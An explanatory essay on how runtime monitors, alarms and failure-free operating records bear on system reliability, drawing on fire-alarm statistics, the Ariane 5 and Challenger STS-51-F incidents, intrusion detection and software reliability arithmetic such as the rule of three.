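# What alarms and continued operation show about failure and safety in monitored systems

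## What does a monitor observe, and how do faults differ from failures?

A monitored system has a device attached that checks it while it runs and signals when something seems wrong. The system may be a power station, a rocket, a piece of software or a house. Engineers call the device a runtime monitor and its signal a fault signal or an alarm. Anyone who relies on the system has two kinds of evidence about its condition, the alarms so far and its continued operation.

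The common optical type of household smoke alarm detects particles in the air. A small lamp shines into a dark chamber, and the alarm sounds when enough particles drift in to scatter light onto a sensor. People infer that there is a fire when the alarm sounds and that all is well when it has been quiet for years, but steam and dust can also set it off, and a fire behind a closed door may send no particles into the chamber for some time.

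England's fire statistics, published by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), show both inferences going wrong. MHCLG's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026) counts 169,717 callouts in twelve months to false alarms "due to apparatus", in which a fire alarm or fire-fighting equipment operated in error, sometimes because somebody set it off by accident. Fire services attended 40,351 building fires in the same period. Alarms therefore sound without a fire on a very large scale, but these figures do not show that four alarms in five are false. Many of the burning buildings had no alarm, so those fires were noticed in some other way. Most domestic false alarms are also missing from the count, because people rarely call the fire service when something like burnt toast sets off an alarm at home.

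MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026) bears on the second inference. It covers 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026. In 19% of them, the home had a smoke alarm that did not operate. In 49% of these cases the products of the fire never reached the detector, and in 17% the fire was in an area the system did not cover, so most of these alarms may have been working properly. Missing or defective batteries explain only about 5% of the cases, and a faulty or badly installed system another 2.4%. Together, battery problems and faulty devices account for about 7% of these fires but about 29% of the casualties, presumably because many of the fires whose smoke never reached a detector stayed small.

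### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people often use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

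A program that controls a greenhouse heater might calculate the average temperature once a minute by adding up the sensor readings received in the past minute and dividing by their number. The programmer forgot to check that this number is not zero, and that missing check is the fault. As long as at least one sensor reports, the division works and the fault lies dormant, possibly for years. If the network switch that links the sensors goes down, no readings arrive and the program divides zero by zero. Avižienis and colleagues call an input that activates a fault in this way its activation pattern. Under the usual rules for floating-point arithmetic, the program does not crash but stores the value "not a number" in place of the average. That value is the error.

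Whether the bad value causes a failure depends on the rest of the system. The program turns the heater on whenever the average is below eight degrees. Testing whether "not a number" is less than eight returns "false", so the heater stays off. If the switch recovers within a minute or two, a proper average overwrites the bad value and the plants are unharmed. An old mechanical thermostat, wired in alongside the program, might also turn the heater on. Avižienis and colleagues describe both ways an error can end without causing a failure. The system may overwrite the wrong part of its state or never need it, or redundancy may keep the error from affecting the service. They add that this redundancy is often unintentional, since it is hard to build a system without any. If neither happens, the air cools below the minimum the grower was promised, and the heating has failed.

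Whether a component in this chain has failed depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The averaging routine failed when it returned something that was not an average, but for the control program that called it, this was only an error. When the program then kept the heater off on a freezing night, the program failed, and the heating system as a whole acquired a fault. The switch had also failed, and its failure reached the program from outside and could do damage only because the check was missing.

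### Where a monitor can attach

A monitor can attach at any point along this chain. One on the component, here the sensor link, would report that readings had stopped. This is the earliest warning available from any position, but it gives little information about the heating, because sensors in many systems drop out briefly without consequence. The monitor also wouldn't reveal the missing check. A dormant fault has by definition produced no error, so every state the running program passes through is correct, and a monitor that reads those states can't detect the fault. Someone has to inspect the code or test it with the input that triggers the fault.

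A monitor on the internal state could test every minute that the stored average is a number between, say, minus 30 and 60. Its main advantage is that it would catch the bad value while the greenhouse was still warm, since there is often time to act between an error and a failure. However, it would also sound for errors that the next minute's readings were about to correct, and it would catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for. If a sensor sticks at 19 degrees, the average will pass the test even on the coldest night of the year. Avižienis and colleagues call an error that is present but undetected a latent error.

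At the output, the monitor observes the commands to the heater, which are the service the program delivers. But "off" looks the same on a warm night as it does after a division by zero. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor needs an independent way to determine the correct command. Software testers call this the oracle problem, because it can be hard to decide whether an output is correct even when it is easy to observe. A separately written control program could serve for comparison, though it would bring faults of its own.

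The last option is to measure the program's effect on the world outside it. A battery-powered thermometer with a buzzer, placed among the plants and not connected to the program, requires no theory of how heating goes wrong, so it will sound even for causes nobody foresaw. But it sounds only after the air is cold. It also sounds when a visitor leaves the door open, even though the program hasn't failed. And on a mild night, the program could wrongly keep the heater off for an hour without the air getting cold enough to set off the buzzer.

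In all four positions, the monitor measures something (a count, a stored value, a command, a temperature) and signals when the measurement meets a condition. The conclusion that the heating has failed is a further inference that a person or another program makes, based partly on assumptions about what usually causes such a measurement.

Those assumptions led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to the two inertial reference units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The active unit and its standby ran the same software, which was almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a variable called horizontal bias grew too large for the number format the program was converting it to. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this and protected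 four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large margin made them safe.

The software detected the error at once. It then did what its specification required after any exception (an operation the processor could not carry out): it reported the failure to the rest of the rocket, stored the details and shut its processor down. This rule came from the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware breakdowns, for which switching to a spare is a sensible cure. The signal correctly reported an exception, but the response was based on the wrong assumption that this unit had broken and the other would be sound. Both units stopped, which Lions and his board describe as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

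### Alarm or silence, failure or none

If a monitor either sounds or stays silent, and a failure is either present or absent, there are four possible cases.

| | Failure present | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Missed failure | True silence |

A *false alarm* is a signal given when the condition the monitor is meant to indicate is absent. Whether an alarm is false therefore depends on what that condition is. A check on the greenhouse program's stored average may correctly signal an error that disappears a minute later without causing a failure. That alarm is false if the check is meant to indicate failures, but not if it is meant to indicate errors. Smoke alarms have the same ambiguity, since one that responds to burnt toast has detected real smoke.

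A *missed failure* is one for which no signal came in time, so an alarm that sounds after the damage belongs in the lower left-hand cell too. The worst occupants of that cell are *silent failures*, during which the system shows no outward sign that its output is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a system that stops delivering any service at all; a failure without a warning is for them an "unsignaled failure".)

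Four measures summarise the table. The *detection rate* is the share of failures for which the monitor raises an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of failure-free cases in which it raises an alarm. The *base rate* is the share of all monitored cases with a failure. The *predictive value* of an alarm is the probability that a failure is present when the alarm sounds.

People confuse the detection rate with the predictive value more often than any other pair of measures. The detection rate, read down the left-hand column, is the proportion of failures that set off the alarm. The predictive value, read along the top row, is the proportion of alarms that had a failure behind them. Someone who hears an alarm needs the predictive value, but the packaging is more likely to list the detection rate. A manufacturer can estimate the detection rate by staging fires in a laboratory, but the predictive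 value also depends on the base rate of fires where the alarm is installed. The bottom row gives the corresponding measure for silence, which is the probability that nothing is wrong when no alarm has sounded.

Each measure is a proportion, and changing its denominator can change the figure a lot. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, which draws on a 2011 housing survey, gives what amounts to a detection rate for household alarms. Hardwired alarms operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in 81%. In the English figures for 2026, the alarm did not operate in about a quarter of the fires in homes that had one. English alarms may be worse, but these figures aren't enough to tell, because the American figure leaves out fires too small to trigger an alarm and the English one includes fires whose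 smoke never reached the detector. The false-alarm rate also depends on its denominator. A monitor that tests the greenhouse program every minute can have a tiny false-alarm rate per check and still wake the grower with a false alarm every week.

A detection rate also doesn't measure how much of the system the monitor examines. That share is its *monitoring coverage*, and the English fires in rooms without a detector are failures of coverage. Avižienis and colleagues instead use "coverage" to mean the probability that a protective technique works given that the error or fault has occurred, which is close to a detection rate.

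Missed failures are harder to count than false alarms. People notice a false alarm when it sounds, but a missed failure is recorded only if somebody discovers it another way. A fire that burns itself out in an empty garage may never appear in government statistics. False alarms can also lead to missed failures. According to an NFPA fact sheet, nuisance alarms are the leading reason people disconnect smoke alarms.

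### What counts as correct service

The table's columns assume that someone can tell whether a failure has occurred, which requires a standard of correct service. This standard is usually a specification, a written description of what the system should do. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie lists two ways a system can fail. The system may not comply with its specification, or the specification may not adequately describe the system's intended function.

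Suppose the greenhouse specification asks for a minimum of five degrees, but the grower has filled the house with tropical orchids that need fifteen. The heating holds the air at six all winter and the orchids die. Nothing has failed according to the specification. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the intended function, so they would call this a failure, and one that reveals a fault in the specification. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, by the harm it did. They also expect the problem to be common, because specifications, like systems, are likely to contain faults. A monitor offers little protection if its designer took the threshold from the same specification, because a buzzer set to sound at five degrees stays quiet when the air is at six.

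The Ariane 5 project partners jointly agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the reference units, so nobody tested the units against it. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. Even the fatal shutdown was correct service when judged by the specification, and the board said the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

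The board identified the fault as a software design error, made worse by the rule for handling exceptions. A rival analysis, *The Ariane Flight Failure*, starts from the board's account of the events but argues that the real causes came earlier, in the capture of the requirements for the rocket and its environment and in the design and dimensioning of the on-board computing system, rather than in software specification or software design. The two agree on the chain of events but disagree about which link should be called the fault, which is why the definition includes the word "adjudged". Engineers who blame the conversion will add a guard to catch that overflow if it recurs, while those who blame the requirements have the larger task of checking what flight each part reused from Ariane 4 was built for.

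## When an alarm sounds, how likely is a failure?

An alarm can sound without a failure for several reasons, and the right fix depends on the reason. The simplest is a faulty sensor. If a loose connection makes the thermometer among the greenhouse plants read minus 40, the buzzer sounds even though the air is warm. The defect is in the monitor, so the heating needs no attention.

In a passing disturbance, the measurement is right but the condition doesn't last. If a visitor holds the greenhouse door open for a minute in January, the air around the thermometer cools, then warms up again before any plant is harmed. Designers often make the alarm wait until the condition has persisted for a while, which shortens the warning time.

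An alarm may also reveal a real fault that a backup keeps from causing a failure. Suppose the control program crashes and a monitor reports the crash, but the old mechanical thermostat keeps the heater running. The heating hasn't failed, but the program still needs repair because the thermostat now has no backup.

A measurement can cross an alarm threshold while the service stays correct, because designers set many thresholds short of failure. For example, if a heating system is meant to keep the air above five degrees and a buzzer sounds when the temperature drops to seven, the heater may hold the air at six on a cold night. The buzzer will sound even though both it and the heating are working as intended.

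Finally, an alarm can be a true warning that somebody acted on. The heater stops at night, the buzzer wakes the grower, and she restarts the heater before the air gets too cold. The log shows an alarm and no failure, just as it does for the loose connection, so anyone who scores alarms by whether a failure followed will count this one as false. The better people respond to alarms, the more true warnings this method miscounts. Suppose the buzzer sounds twenty times in a winter, and on five of those nights the plants would have frozen if the grower had not responded. A quarter of the alarms were true warnings, but the log contains twenty alarms and no frozen plants, so a new owner might well get rid of the buzzer.

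Scoring such an alarm correctly requires estimating what would have happened without the intervention. This is difficult in a working greenhouse but sometimes possible in experiments on monitors for AI systems. People can also make the opposite mistake when they act on a false alarm, see no failure, and believe they prevented one.

### From the detection rate to the predictive value

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 sessions, and 10 of them contain a failure. The monitor has a detection rate of 95%, and it also sounds an alarm in 1% of the sessions without a failure. We can expect alarms in 9.5 of the 10 sessions with a failure and in about 100 of the 9,990 without one. About 9.5 of the roughly 109 alarms are therefore true, which gives a predictive value of about 9%.

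The general formula comes from the same count. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate per session. Among *N* sessions, *Nb* contain a failure, and the monitor sounds in *Nbd* of these. The remaining *N*(1 − *b*) sessions contain no failure, and it sounds in *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of them. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels *N*:

predictive value = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

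This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of evidence given its cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence. For the same monitor, the result varies greatly with the base rate.

| Failed sessions in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |

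Two customers could therefore buy identical monitors, and one might find that nearly every alarm is real while the other finds that almost none are. Making a system more reliable also makes its alarms less likely to be real, because there are fewer failures to detect.

When failures are rare, a better detection rate hardly raises the predictive value of an alarm. If the monitor in the example caught all ten failures, the predictive value would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise the predictive value to 49%.

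The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by *d*/*f*, which is 95 for this monitor. The odds before the alarm were 1 to 999, so afterwards they are 95 to 999, or slightly less than 1 to 10. If a second monitor with the same rates also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again and the probability of a failure reaches 90%. The second alarm is much less informative if the two monitors tend to make the same errors.

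### Axelsson on intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system searches records of computer activity for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to a hypothetical installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and estimated from an earlier study that each would affect about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

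A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events would produce two true alarms and one false alarm on an average day, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, the share falls to 58%. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the detector handles 99.9% of harmless events correctly, but there are so many of them that the installation still gets 100 false alarms a day. Only about 2% of alarms are then real, even with perfect detection.

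Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises intrusions. He recommended judging the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. He found that several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed, although the best came close to meeting it.

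Under the same assumptions, an event in Axelsson's installation that triggers no alarm is close to 100% likely to be harmless, whatever the detection rate. The figure would be 99.998% even if the detector were unplugged, because 99.998% of all events are harmless.

Axelsson's conclusion depends on base rates that he assumed, and he called the probabilities "subjective at present". It also depends on what counts as one case. An impostor who uses a stolen account for a week may leave traces in far more than ten records, which gives the detector many more chances. Axelsson accepted that his scenario fits this kind of intrusion less well than a quick attack over a network. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits the argument and calls on researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. This is useful in practice because a broken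 sensor and a contained fault can add equally to the false-alarm rate but need different repairs.

### How repeated checks add up

The worked example used a false-alarm rate per session, but many monitors check a system hundreds of times in a session. Suppose each check has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent. The probability that 1,000 checks produce no false alarms is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%.

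If each session in the worked example contained 1,000 such checks, the monitor would raise a false alarm in about 6,300 of the 9,990 sessions without a failure. Even if it caught all ten failures, only about one in 630 sessions with an alarm would contain a failure. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 checks below 5%, the false alarm rate per check would have to be below about 1 in 19,500.

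These calculations assume that checks are independent, but successive checks on one system are often related. Steam that sets off a smoke alarm now will probably still be there a second later. Dependence doesn't change the average of one false alarm per 1,000 checks, but it changes how the false alarms cluster. If each disturbance causes ten false alarms in a row, disturbances must be a tenth as frequent to keep the same average, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks falls to about 10%. If all 1,000 checks share a single cause and always agree, the chance is only 0.1%, but a false alarm then sounds on every check. Dependence can also raise the chance. If a pump regularly triggers a false alarm once every 1,000 checks, every run of 1,000 checks will include one. Measuring the false-alarm rate over a whole session or day is therefore safer than calculating it from the rate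 per check.

Repeating a check may not help detection either. If a greenhouse's temperature sensor is stuck at 19 degrees, it will pass the check every time, so a thousand checks are no more likely to reveal the cold than one.

### A sound engine shuts down

On 29 July 1985, the space shuttle Challenger took off on mission STS-51-F. In each of its three main engines, two sensors measured the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine that drove the high-pressure fuel pump. The sensors were very thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rose with temperature. If the temperature passed a limit called the redline, the engine's controller would shut the engine down before it could explode. The controller also had a reasonableness limit, beyond which it ignored a reading as a sensor fault.

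NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) records that one sensor on engine 1 began to malfunction two minutes after lift-off, and the other apparently failed at 221 seconds. According to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the Johnson Space Center's newsletter, the controller detected that the second sensor's reading was bad, which left the engine's protection dependent on the first. That sensor's reading drifted above the redline but stayed within the range the controller treated as plausible, so the controller shut the engine down at 343 seconds.

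The engine was almost certainly sound. If the pump had been running hot, flight engineers would have expected an oxidiser valve to move to give the pump more power, but the valve hadn't moved. The discharge pressures were also normal. The controller had acted on one measurement that was inconsistent with others from the same engine.

Challenger could still reach a lower orbit than planned on two engines, and the crew burned about 4,100 pounds of manoeuvring fuel, mainly to shed weight. If the engine had stopped a few seconds earlier, they might have had to land at high speed in Spain. The shuttle's system had disabled the temperature shutdown on the other two engines to guard against more sensor failures. Once Challenger could reach Europe on a single engine, seven minutes into the flight, Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, wanted the shutdown protection back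 on. She explained that controllers don't want to inhibit the sensors "unless we really have to".

About a minute later, Challenger passed the point where it could lose a second engine and still both land in Europe and safely dispose of its fuel tank. At 493 seconds, a sensor on engine 3 crossed the redline, and within a few seconds its reading had become unreasonable too. The engine's remaining sensor was close to the redline but within limits. Howard had now lost three of six sensors, but the engines' other readings looked good. She called for the crew to inhibit the automatic shutdown, and both engines ran until the shuttle reached orbit. The mission lasted eight days, a day longer than planned.

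Howard had to decide whether a high reading came from a hot pump or a bad sensor. Three sensors had failed in a few minutes, so a bad sensor was much more likely than it would have been at lift-off. Shutting down a sound engine was also much more dangerous than it had been a minute earlier. She still took a risk, because an engine that really was overheating could have exploded.

It remains uncertain whether Howard's call prevented a shutdown of engine 3. Before shutting the engine down, the controller needed three successive readings above the redline, taken a second apart, and the reading then had to pass a logic test. Tom Holloway, the chief of the flight directors' office, said the call "potentially could have saved the Shuttle" but that it was very difficult to know whether the sensor really would have stopped the engine. Nobody can observe what would have happened without her call,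 or what engine 1 would have done if it had kept running. Without the valve and pressure data, NASA might have concluded that shutting down engine 1 had prevented an explosion.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* (1985), the sensors' manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had been investigating their weakness since November 1983. Three sensors had failed during earlier launches, though never two at once. Eighteen shuttle flights preceded STS-51-F. If all three failures were among the six sensors that Howard was watching, and sensors fail independently, each had about a 3% chance of failing on a given flight. Both sensors on one of the engines would then fail together about once in 430 flights.

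That estimate is rough, and the part most likely to be wrong is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Rocketdyne's engineers found that the platinum wire weakened at 1,970 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature used to join parts of the sensor during manufacture. Every sensor made this way had been through the same damaging heat. Rocketdyne lowered the temperature to 1,800 degrees, and NASA fitted the new sensors to the next shuttle. Two sensors with a shared weakness are much less than twice as good as one. Comparing them with the valve position was a better test because the valve could not fail for the same reason.

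### When the workshop finds nothing

Airlines regularly have to decide whether an alarm came from a fault. When an electronic unit's built-in test reports a defect, a mechanic may replace the unit so that the aircraft can leave, and a workshop then tests the removed unit. If it passes, the workshop records "no fault found".

The share of removed units with no fault found can differ from the share of false alarms. A cracked joint may open only in the cold and vibration of flight and close again on the bench, in which case the alarm was true and the workshop's test missed the fault. The mechanic may also have removed a sound unit when the defect was in the wiring next to it. Some removals follow a pilot's complaint, without any built-in alarm. Because the workshop's test can miss faults, a unit with no fault found on three successive visits is suspicious, especially if the alarm returns whenever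 the airline refits it.

Even a workshop that made no mistakes could not measure the false-alarm rate, because most of the cases in which nothing was wrong never reach it. A built-in test could give a false alarm on only one flight in 10,000, and most of its alarms would still be false if real faults set it off even less often.

### When the response does the damage

On Ariane 5, the monitor correctly detected an error, but the calculation that produced it no longer had a use. The calculation was part of software that aligned the inertial reference unit before launch, while the rocket stood at a known, fixed position. On earlier Arianes, this software kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown stopped in its last few seconds could restart without a realignment taking 45 minutes or more. Lions and his board found that the feature had been useful once,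 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 also built up horizontal speed faster, so the horizontal bias value exceeded 32,767, the largest number its 16-bit signed integer format could hold. The exception correctly signaled an error, but it was a false alarm about the unit's ability to guide the rocket. If the software had handled the error and kept running, the rocket would have lost only a result it didn't need in flight.

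Shutting down in response to the error made it fatal. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next data cycle, at most 72 milliseconds later. The on-board computer, which steered the rocket, then had no working unit to switch to. The active unit's output included a diagnostic pattern, which the computer processed as flight data, and it swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the boosters tore away from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

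The shutdown rule was meant for random hardware breakdowns, but a design fault in software that both units share will stop them both, since both are processing data from the same flight. The exception didn't indicate which kind of fault had caused it. The designers had in effect assumed that the probability of a design fault was close to zero.

The board objected to this assumption. It said the project had treated software as correct until shown to be at fault, and it favoured assuming software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It also suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude instead of shutting down. Restarting a unit in flight was not feasible because the attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

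### Why a false alarm may still be worth answering

Alarms that are usually false can still be worth investigating. In the worked example, an alarm raises the probability of a failure from 0.1% to about 9%. Investigating every alarm means checking about 109 of 10,000 sessions, and can be expected to find 9.5 of the 10 failures. Finding as many by picking sessions at random would mean checking 9,500. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

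Whether to act on an alarm depends on the drawbacks of responding as well as the harm a missed failure would cause, and the first response need not be the most drastic one. Checking a valve position takes almost no effort and leaves the engine running. Someone whose smoke alarm has sounded ten times because of toast should still get out of bed when it sounds at three in the morning, since nobody is cooking then and the usual explanation doesn't apply.

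## How much does a long run without failure prove?

If a greenhouse heater has run for ten winters without failing, how much that record proves depends mainly on how many chances the heater had to fail. If each chance is an independent trial with probability *p* of failure, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run without failure is unlikely when *p* is high, so it is evidence against a high *p*.

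Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, and about 0.03%, or one failure in roughly 3,300 trials, after 10,000.

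Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit its example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Showing with 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

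In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the surgeons had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

The 95% means that if *p* were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It isn't the probability that *p* is below the bound. To get that probability, we also need to know how plausible each value of *p* was before the trials began, just as we need a base rate to interpret an alarm.

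### From trials to operating hours

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is exp(−λ*t*). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/*t*. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, we therefore need about three billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines.

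Engineers work to such targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

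Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait, on average, 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

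Speeding up the tests helps only some systems. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tester can't run through them much faster than the aircraft would. But if a protection system has to act once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so the real saving would be smaller.

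Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem either. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program far beyond its data and estimated that the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

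Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate of joint failures could be one in ten million hours, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal any. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

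### Even odds of another run as long

The rule of three gives a pessimistic bound, but someone deciding whether to rely on a system may want to know how long it is likely to keep running. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t* failure-free hours, the observer gives each rate λ a weight proportional to exp(−λ*t*), the probability that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging over these weights, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

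*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 95% chance of running for at least another 53 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that these starting beliefs are "rather unrealistic", because engineers normally know something about a system before they test it. They therefore worked out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after seeing it run for only 1,000 hours without failure. In their example, the engineer would have to start by giving it a 46% chance, so the test adds only four percentage points.

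### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

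A fleet ten times safer than human drivers would still have about a one in four chance of failing this test by having a death within 275 million miles. One death would raise the total distance required to about 435 million miles, but it wouldn't show that the cars were dangerous.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet's record provides useful evidence about them sooner. A large fleet will have some injuries, so the natural test is to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths. A car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that makes it fail to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway.

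A company may also change its software many times while its cars accumulate miles. Counting all the miles together assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous, but a record that starts at the last update is much shorter.

### The case for relying on experience

Some products accumulate operating hours much faster than any test could. A pressure sensor with 100,000 copies in service accumulates 300 million hours across all copies in about four months. Engineers call an argument from such a record "proven in use", and it is attractive for older software components that were not written to a safety standard.

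IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, ranks safety functions in four integrity levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces an annex's guidance on how much failure-free history existing software needs at each level. These are the figures for 95% confidence.

| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
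|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

Each entry applies the rule of three to the stricter end of the range. The annex is advisory, and the civil aviation software standard, DO-178C, doesn't accept failure rates for software.

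Daniels and Tudor agree with the aviation standard. They argue that hardware wears out at random, whereas a program given the same input in the same state will always do the same thing. Defenders of the statistics, including Littlewood, agree that software is deterministic but say the probability describes our uncertainty about when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. The defenders seem right in principle, since we also give probabilities for a shuffled pack of cards whose order is already fixed. It is harder to tell whether past inputs are a fair sample of future ones.

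Experience is worth more when there is already good reason to think that a system has no relevant faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this in a formula:

P(survive *n*) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here P(survive *n*) is the probability that the software gets through *n* future demands without a failure, *q* is the probability that it has no faults that could cause the failures in question, and *p* is the probability that it fails on any one demand if it has such a fault. The formula assumes that demands are independent. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the probability of survival falls towards *q* but never below it. If *q* is 0.9, the software has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it.

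A clean record raises *q*, the probability that the software has no faults, by an amount that depends on *p*, the probability that a faulty version would fail on any one demand. Suppose *q* is 50% and the software then handles 3,000 demands correctly. If a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, it would probably have failed by now, and *q* rises to 95%. If a faulty version would fail once in a million, *q* stays at almost exactly 50%.

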